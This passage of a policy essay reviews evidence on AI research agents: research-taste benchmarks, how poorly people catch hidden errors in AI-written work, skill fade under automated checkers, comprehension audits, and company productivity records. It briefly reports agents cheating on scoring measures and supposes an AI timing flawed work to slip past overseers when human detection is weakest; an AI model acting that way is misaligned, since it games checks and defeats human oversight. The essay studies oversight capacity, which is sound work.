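The choice of cases probably matters most. In Anthropic's 129 detours, a person had gone wrong, whereas in the 92 pairs in TASTE, a person felt sure and colleagues usually agreed. Models do well when compared with people's worst decisions but poorly when compared with their best. The detour test alone also shows this reversal, as the models' win rate fell from 64% to about 20% when Anthropic changed the cases but kept the same kind of decision and judge.

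The two tests are mostly compatible. Neither used a random sample of research decisions, and an employer would need one to estimate how often to trust the model over the researcher.

### Finding a problem worth working on

In all of these tests, people supplied the problem or the list of options. Agents do much worse when they have to come up with a direction themselves. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small experiments that might justify a larger study. A separate agent then attempted all 415 proposals. AI reviewers rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. But 66% of the experiments extended the original paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models began with the same experiment in all eight of their attempts.

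The agents weren't very good at ranking their own ideas either. Their top choice matched the reviewers' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well as using its top choice. Kanke had no human comparison group, and two of the three AI reviewers were also among the models under test, so the study can't show whether people would have chosen better.

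*IdeaTaste* (2026) does compare models with people, on a much larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on research available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The models found the topics and general methods that people later used, but rarely the same concrete plans. Most of the proposals unlike anything people published were probably weaker rather than brilliant, since experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI gave them the lowest ratings.

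Agents also struggle when people give them a good question but leave everything else open. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by a team based at Princeton, describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The team reports that the agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a lack of money or time doesn't explain the failure, because the agents had plenty of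 both left.

Choosing research also requires knowing when to reject an idea. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 70B identified only 5% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A harsher prompt raised this to 56%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Making a model stricter therefore isn't the same as improving its judgement. Llama is well behind the current frontier, so the exact numbers matter less than this trade-off.

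There is no agreed measure of a good research problem, which weakens all of this work. *TastyBench*, an early attempt from 2025, tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the work also raised doubts about whether citations are a good measure of taste. Expert preferences and resemblance to later papers are also flawed measures, because a whole field can be wrong about what is important. Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget to divide among their own experiments. This would be closer to what a research leader does.

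### When volume can replace taste

Anthropic argues that the number of ideas agents can test may compensate for their lack of taste. Its own results and those of Chen and colleagues support this for problems with cheap experiments and a trustworthy score. An agent that can make 150 attempts doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. In the production function, judgement and execution are close substitutes on such problems, so automation makes a good director less valuable.

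But a team that needs six weeks and thousands of chips for each experiment can't make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days. If nobody has found a way to measure success, more experiments produce more results without showing which are good. On these problems, judgement and execution are poor substitutes for each other, and cheaper agents make good judgement more valuable.

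Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. AI already seems to be learning to choose the next step on a well-defined problem. A fellowship that mainly taught people to tune experiments towards a known score would prepare them to compete with a system that costs a thirtieth as much. There is much less evidence that AI is getting better at choosing the problem itself, and all but one of the models in TASTE still performed close to chance.

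Judging by these tests, people are still needed to decide what is worth studying, turn a vague concern into something measurable, and recognise when a whole line of work should end. There is much less need for people whose main strength is picking the next experiment once those decisions are made. Most of the scores also depended on people building measures that the agents couldn't easily cheat, and even then Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the methods their agents submitted.

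## How well people check AI research, and whether that skill lasts

A research team can rely on an agent's result only if someone can tell whether it is right. Hardly anyone has measured how well people check AI research. The nearest evidence comes from programmers who check AI-written code and referees who check scientific papers, and both groups miss many errors.

### Errors that look fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers had told everyone that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code, yet participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

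In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, so laziness doesn't explain the unfixed errors. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a cancelled charge didn't expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants tested a risk that came from the task's own requirements in 40 cases, produced evidence of the error in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors without a targeted test. The largest drop, from 71 to 40, came at the first step, when participants didn't work out what could have gone wrong.

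Programming skill helped participants fix the hidden errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though participants rated their own skill and only seven called themselves advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a government recruiting checkers should be wary of CVs that mainly show years of working with agents. The 39% figure shouldn't be applied to research, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

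Telling people to be careful may not help much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer but didn't scan it in any more detail. The researchers didn't score how many errors people found, so the extra time may still have been useful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, an obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people.

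*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an earlier controlled study in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. The reviews helped them find more minor problems, but did not help them find additional serious ones or save time.

### More output than anyone can read

Referees of scientific papers are also poor at finding errors. In controlled trials summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), they found between a quarter and a third of the errors researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training them helped little.

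Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran into the problem. They gave groups of agents a field of theoretical research, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Using subscriptions that cost $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers within weeks, which the two researchers estimate would take them months to review fully. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the researchers could read in a week. The researchers had checked only part of the output, and found no major scientific error in that part.

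Outsiders often lack the materials they need to check AI research at all. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call this the verification gap. They examined 24 systems that automate some part of research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new. These figures count only what developers disclose, so they don't measure how well anyone checks the research. A company's own staff may have all the missing records, but a public evaluator, however skilled, probably wouldn't have them unless a law or an agreement provided access.

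The best evidence on how much attention people give to code in AI projects comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which counted human reviewers' comments on proposed code changes in open-source projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the original rate for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Meanwhile, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%.

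Multiplying the two changes gives a rough idea of what happened. With 2.83 times as much code and 36% to 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments would be between 1.0 and 1.3 times what it was. Reviewers seem to be doing about as much commenting as before and spreading it over nearly three times as much code. (The figures for code and comments cover slightly different sets of changes, so this is only an approximation.)

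Fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean worse checking, because AI may write longer code for the same job and automated tools may now catch the trivial points people used to comment on. The group without detectable AI use probably contains some AI-written code, since Bodkin and colleagues could identify only the AI use that left traces. Still, people formally reviewed about 80% of the changes in that group throughout the period, so a company that tracked only approvals would not have noticed the drop in comments.

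### Auditing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. It works a little like the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. The auditors learn the company's systems and methods, as a new technical employee would. They need to be as qualified as specialists in the subject.
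2. They follow the research as it happens, through code changes, experiments, computing allocations and approvals for large training runs. They look for signs that staff have stopped reading what agents produce.
3. They choose a piece of work to audit, such as a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some at random and some because the warning signs look bad.
4. They study the work before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they reached their results. They may use AI to find a file but not to answer a question. At least one person has to be able to explain each important aspect, but nobody has to explain things about AI models that the whole field doesn't understand.
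5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, which the team can appeal. After a failure, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Individuals face no punishment, but repeated failures cost their unit its authority to release systems.
6. A review board studies the results across many audits and adjusts the standards.

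A modest number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction p of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a quarter of projects failing, 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching one. With 5% failing, the auditors would need 90.

Nobody has piloted the scheme. It also tests verification only indirectly, because a team might explain its design fluently and still have missed an error in it. The auditors would need to be able to do the work themselves and be willing to spend months inside a company, so they would come from the same small group of people that the companies want to hire. If a government made such audits compulsory without training more auditors, it would mostly move people who already check research from one job to another.

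### What a proof checker leaves to people

Computers can now check some results more reliably than any person. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found the results, including a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the mathematical problems behind two American encryption standards. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People could therefore know that the argument held without checking it line by line themselves.

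A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack didn't put anyone's data in danger. Breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). But the panel expects people to improve the attack. It still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because the older systems are far easier for a quantum computer to break, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports. It also asked the American standards agency to give priority to more varied methods, even if they are somewhat less efficient, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

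To give this advice, the cryptographers had to know things the proof doesn't cover, including which key sizes people use, how much computation the best existing attacks need, whether an attack of this kind is likely to improve and what effect a delay would have. A computer can confirm a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so someone also has to check that the statement in Lean matches the claim in the paper, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out about another recent proof.

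The work has changed since an earlier scare in April 2024, when a researcher claimed to have found a quantum attack on lattice problems and experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. In 2026, correctness was easy to check, yet Anthropic still shared its findings with several cryptographers two weeks before publishing, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. Rumours spread in the meantime. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, reassured the public that the major cryptocurrencies were safe, and later asked why that had been left to people like him. Governments need a few people who can tell the public what is safe, quickly and with authority.

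Most AI research can't be checked by proving a theorem. If a team claims that its model learns algebra better when it starts with easy problems, an agent can rerun the experiment, but someone has to decide whether the comparison was fair.

AI reviewers can do part of this checking, and they are already good at finding ordinary mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't count false alarms, which matter a lot to whoever has to follow them up. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers confirmed that 83% of the problems an AI checker reported in published AI papers were real.

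Several scientists quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) noted that an AI reviewer had also opened a paper's code, which human referees rarely bother to do, and found problems there.

AI reviewers do worse when finding an error requires knowledge that isn't in the material they are checking. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes some very small tests in which Claude found every textbook programming error, but its success rate on errors that depended on unstated knowledge of the field ranged from 0% to 100%. In all five attempts at one case, Claude raised a different issue and declared the faulty calculation correct.

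Human referees find at most a third of planted errors, and AI models appear to do much better, although the two were tested on different papers and errors. Paying scarce experts to look for ordinary slips would therefore be hard to justify. People are more useful for noticing what is missing, supplying knowledge that nobody wrote down, and deciding what a correct result means. Some of that advantage may not last, since the evidence on omissions consists of seven errors and the next generation of models may well catch them.

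### How a better checker can weaken the people behind it

If AI does most of the checking, people get less practice at it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models what happens when the automated checker then breaks down or meets work it can't handle. The paper focuses on verification capacity, people's ability to find a given kind of error without the checker's help.

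In their model, the chance of detecting an error depends on the total evidence available:

detection = Φ(√(B + K + G) − 1.645)

B is the evidence anyone could use without special training (0.25 here), K is the staff's skill, and G is what the checker adds. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. The 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%. When the checker fails, G drops to zero, leaving the organisation with only B and K.

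The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for. Both cost money, but so do missed errors. Gan and Gan compare three checkers, each of which has been working for a long time before it fails:

| Checker | What it adds (G) | Staff skill kept (K) | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
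| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers are illustrative. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate at which skill fades and the strength of each checker, and no real organisation is known to have fallen to 21.5%.

In the formula, if staff have a skill of 0.48, one more unit raises detection by about ten percentage points with the weak checker but only about 0.2 points with the strong one, which already catches nearly everything. Even a careful organisation with the strong checker therefore stops paying for practice, although it bears the full loss from every error and knows that its staff will lose their skill.

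The organisation with the strong checker may not be making a mistake. Averaged over good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. A hospital or a software firm might reasonably accept that. It is much harder to accept if someone can choose when the errors arrive, because an attacker, or an AI system trying to get bad work past its overseers, would wait until people were catching only one error in five.

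A rule that sets a minimum standard would deal with this more directly than better management would. In the model, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors at any time raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strong checker and not at all for the other two. There is a good argument for imposing such a rule from outside, because a company doesn't bear all the harm from its errors. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm lets its detection rate at the first failure fall to 23% instead of 50%.

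A promise to retrain people after a failure is not enough. Suppose that staff lose 10% of their skill each period and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay sufficiently skilled until then, the organisation must start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs (1/0.9³). While it waits for the training to take effect, it can slow down or accept more false alarms. If the organisation with the strong checker accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the first failure, but it would also carry out many more needless investigations.

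The model treats human skill and the checker as substitutes, which is an important weakness. The cryptography example suggests that a good checker sometimes makes expert interpretation more valuable, in which case a better checker might give organisations a reason to keep more experts. The model also covers only failures that people notice, and nobody starts retraining when a checker fails silently.

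### Evidence that skill fades

The closest real case comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

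A fall of about a fifth is large, but the study was observational. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, the doctors may have put less effort into procedures without the AI, or something else may have changed. Gan and Gan accept that the study can't separate these explanations from a real loss of skill. Doctors who have stopped trying as hard would need a different remedy from doctors who can no longer spot adenomas.

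Aviation offers some evidence that expert skills fade without practice. In simulator tests that Gan and Gan cite, airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that flying by hand requires. Among 126 randomly selected pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise manual approach. If checking research is similar, a distinguished career would be weak evidence that someone can still find errors unaided.

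AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that the developers who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and weren't significantly faster on average. Because these experiments were randomised, they are stronger evidence of causation than the colonoscopy study. But they involved learning only one library, so they can't show how years of working with AI affect an expert. The results also depended on how people used the AI.

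Of the 21 experienced developers surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 about subtle errors that pass review.

### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require regular practice rather than leaving it to the employer. In the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licence active. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Every operator also takes a yearly operating test and practises responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

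A government could apply the same approach to people who check AI research, starting with its own evaluators. Gan and Gan suggest three parts:

- a minimum amount of checking without AI help
- a regular unaided test
- a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum

The test would use planted errors. An examiner might take an analysis known to be sound, leak some of the test data into the training data or swap in the wrong statistical test, and see who notices. The test would also need clean analyses, because otherwise a checker could score perfectly by rejecting everything. With 100 flawed and 100 clean cases, an organisation could tell whether its staff were catching about half the errors or nine in ten, but it couldn't detect a small loss of skill from one period to the next.

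Somebody also has to record how often people practise the skill. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, but three years later its auditor found that the regulator couldn't properly determine how often pilots did so.

The comparison with reactors is limited because a reactor's emergencies are mostly known in advance and change little from year to year, while each generation of AI models may make new kinds of mistake. A test with planted errors measures whether people can find the errors the examiner thought of. Examiners would therefore have to keep updating the test from real failures, which companies may not want to share.

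### Where later checkers will come from

Practice rules maintain the skills of existing experts but don't train new ones. If companies hire fewer juniors for the routine work that taught today's checkers to spot errors, experienced checkers could become scarce years later, when the present ones leave. A company has little reason to prevent this on its own, since a junior it paid to train can take the skill to a competitor.

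Zhang (2026) makes the strongest version of the argument in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*. He holds that checking requires the same expertise as producing, so someone who has never done a task can't reliably judge whether AI did it well. He wants supervisors to identify the tasks that mainly serve as training and keep students from handing them to AI until they have mastered them. He also wants researchers to keep practising the tasks they delegate.

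This argument is about social science, and Zhang hasn't tested it. It also seems too strong. Someone unable to write the code could still have caught the refund error by entering a charge and an equal refund. But better programmers did catch more errors in that experiment, so the claim probably contains a good deal of truth.

The main reply is that people can learn to check research without doing the routine work for real. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education which found that simulation with deliberate practice (repeated exercises aimed at a particular skill) taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. AI research looks well suited to this approach. An instructor can plant an error in a sound experiment with little effort and tell the student an hour later what she missed. In a real laboratory, she might not find out for months, or ever.

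The programming experiment provides slight evidence of this too. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of hidden errors that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their checks better and understood the results faster, though they didn't check more often. But some may just have learned to expect hidden errors, and training did little for the journal referees, so a short course is unlikely to be enough.

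Simulated exercises are weakest at teaching the skills for which people are most needed. It is easy to write an exercise about data leakage, but much harder to write one that teaches someone to notice that an important experiment is missing or that the team has asked the wrong question. Routine work also exposes people to problems that instructors would not think of. Until there is better evidence, it would be sensible for governments to fund both exercises with planted errors, which train people to spot common faults, and protected junior posts in which people do some research by hand and check AI work before they see the automated report.

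Gan and Gan describe an experiment that would show how much of the routine work is worth protecting. Teams would receive an automated checker in random order, so that researchers could compare teams that had it with teams still waiting. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive extra training. Everyone would take regular tests without the checker. If the trained teams kept their skill while the others lost it, training exercises could replace a good part of the old apprenticeship. If both groups declined, governments would have to protect much more of the routine work.

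## Records of how staff and users work with AI agents

AI companies keep records of how their staff use agents. These records come from real projects, so they can show which parts of the work people still do themselves. However, companies find it much harder to measure progress than to count code.

### Who writes the code and who runs the work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company's higher estimate of 90% or more also covers scripts and experimental code. Google and OpenAI report shares of at least 75%, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

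The amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines of code aren't necessarily better.

Bodkin and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development and at least "collaborated" on more than 90%. These labels come from Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5. AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. If the 26% also includes work at higher levels, AI collaborates on roughly two-thirds of research and development without leading it.

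The 80% figure alone doesn't show how much Anthropic needs its researchers, because a researcher who writes no code may still decide how to divide up a job, what to try after a failure and when to stop.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person still approves the result even when AI leads, but the definition doesn't require that person to understand it. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

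OpenAI publishes similar records. According to its September 2026 report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully over the previous six months. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. This share may understate the agents' role in planning, because a plan is much shorter than a program, and an agent can recommend cancelling a month of experiments in one sentence.

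Agents need less help than they used to. By May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged the sessions and counted a success only if the agent had clearly done the job without needing correction. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken two or three days.

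People's share of the planning may shrink too. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They kept strategy for themselves, along with design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. But planning and designing code grew from 1% to 10% of the staff's Claude Code use in six months.

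*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd. He extrapolates Anthropic's figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. A short trend in a subjective rating is a poor basis for such an exact date, but the trend does strengthen the case against relying on new degrees.

The clearest shortage in these records is of people to check the work. As Anthropic's engineers merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website.

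Anthropic's staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, and someone has to choose among them. So the company is short of capacity to direct and verify the work, even though code is now easy to produce.

### Four times the output, less than twice the pace

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In its August 2026 Risk Report, however, the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

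Both statements can be true, because one person's output isn't the same as a company's pace. Research also depends on computing power, and faster researchers don't automatically get more of it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall pace = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, the overall pace rises by a factor of 2.1 when researchers work four times as fast, and by a factor of 1.8 when they work three times as fast. Anthropic expected the true gain in researchers' speed in March to be somewhat below four times, which would make the overall pace about double or slightly less.

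The exponents are guesses, and other estimates of the speed-up needed to double the pace are higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that researchers would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic estimated that it would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research finds that very hard to believe. Anthropic's estimate also conflicts with Greenblatt's formula, under which a fortyfold speed-up would make the pace more than seven times as fast.

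People also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to their inexperience with AI. Few of Anthropic's staff are inexperienced with it, so they may overestimate by less.

Another difficulty is that people use agents for jobs they would never have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the work. Anthropic would probably never have paid an engineer to do that, so counting the fixes as four years of progress would be a mistake.

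For this reason, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed of work from its value in a survey on AI use, and expects measures of speed to be too high. In a later METR (2026) experiment, some developers said they chose different tasks when they had agents. Anthropic tried to avoid this in its March question by asking only about projects people would have worked on regardless, but the company acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

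METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR concluded that the survey was poor evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was a problem, and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but relied on other evidence, so its criticism applies to surveys whether their results are reassuring or exciting.

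By October 2026, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. These estimates came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort.

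METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If staff really were 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would put the pace at almost four times what it would be without AI. That is higher than METR's estimate, so either the staff are overestimating their productivity or the formula gives too much weight to labour. Nothing in the records supports the conclusion that a company needs only a twelfth of its researchers, which a government might draw if it took the polls literally.

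Anthropic may also have understated the acceleration in August. METR, which saw both the public Risk Report and a private version, said the public one "overall understates" it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. AI had probably brought Anthropic's research close to double speed by the autumn, with a wide margin of error, and individual researchers probably gained more than the company as a whole.

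### What eight times as much code implies about judgement

The amount of code also gives some indirect evidence on σ, which measures how easily execution can replace other kinds of work. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that they divide their time sensibly, and that AI helps only with the coding.

If extra code were useless without extra thinking, researchers would spend most of the time they saved on thinking. With a fixed recipe (σ = 0), they could at most double their code, because even a researcher who no longer had to spend any time on coding would have only twice as much time for everything else. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Kwa works out what would have to be true for different values of σ:

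| σ | Code produced per hour of coding, compared with before | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

Kwa finds the first row implausible and concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5. If so, the strictest version of the Amdahl's law argument is wrong for coding, and researchers can get some value from extra code without doing more of their other work. But σ could still be above or below 1, which determines whether that other work becomes more or less valuable.

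The third column suggests a way to tell whether σ is above or below 1. If Anthropic's researchers now spend much less than half their time on coding, σ is below 1 and their other work has become more valuable. If they spend much more than half, σ is above 1 and easier coding is replacing some of that work. A company could settle this with a decent survey of how its researchers spend their time, but it would have to decide whether supervising a coding agent counts as coding.

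Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The main worry is that AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting for that would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold, which still rules out a fixed recipe, and the gain in a researcher's total output to about twofold. Researchers may also write code of little use because agents make it fun. Work other than coding includes running experiments and writing up results as well as judgement, so σ in this calculation is only a rough guide to how well agents replace judgement.

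### Who succeeds with an agent

Nearly all the people covered by records from inside a frontier AI company are experts, so those records can't show how much expertise matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is more useful for that. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude was therefore already making nearly a third of the planning decisions, even though most of the users didn't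 work at a frontier company.

The classifier also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a novice. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case.

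Experts got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, while an expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

Users rated intermediate or higher also succeeded more often than novices. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and the record contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved work that matched the request. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

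Expertise also helped in sessions that ran into trouble, where novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

A user's profession mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than that group. Managers may be good at giving instructions, or they may be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

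### What this means for training

The results suggest that knowing the field matters more than being a programmer, and that working competence brings most of the benefit. Moving from novice to intermediate raises the verified success rate by about 13 percentage points, while moving from intermediate to expert adds five at most. A government that wants many people to use agents well would therefore probably gain more from teaching novices the basics of a field than from turning competent people into specialists.

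People who direct agents in AI research need to know the field itself, including how training runs fail, what makes a comparison fair and how much results vary by chance. A physicist who understands experimental statistics may need to learn only part of this, but an accountant would need to learn nearly all of it, even if she directs agents well in accounting.

Programming is still worth teaching, and a course for people who will check AI research should include it. Anthropic couldn't observe whether the code worked after a session ended, and it accepted passing tests as hard evidence of success. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, code with hidden errors passed the supplied tests, so Anthropic might have counted some of those failures as verified successes. Better programmers fixed more of those errors. Programming skill may therefore matter quite a lot for finding out that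 a result is wrong, even if it matters little for getting one that looks finished.

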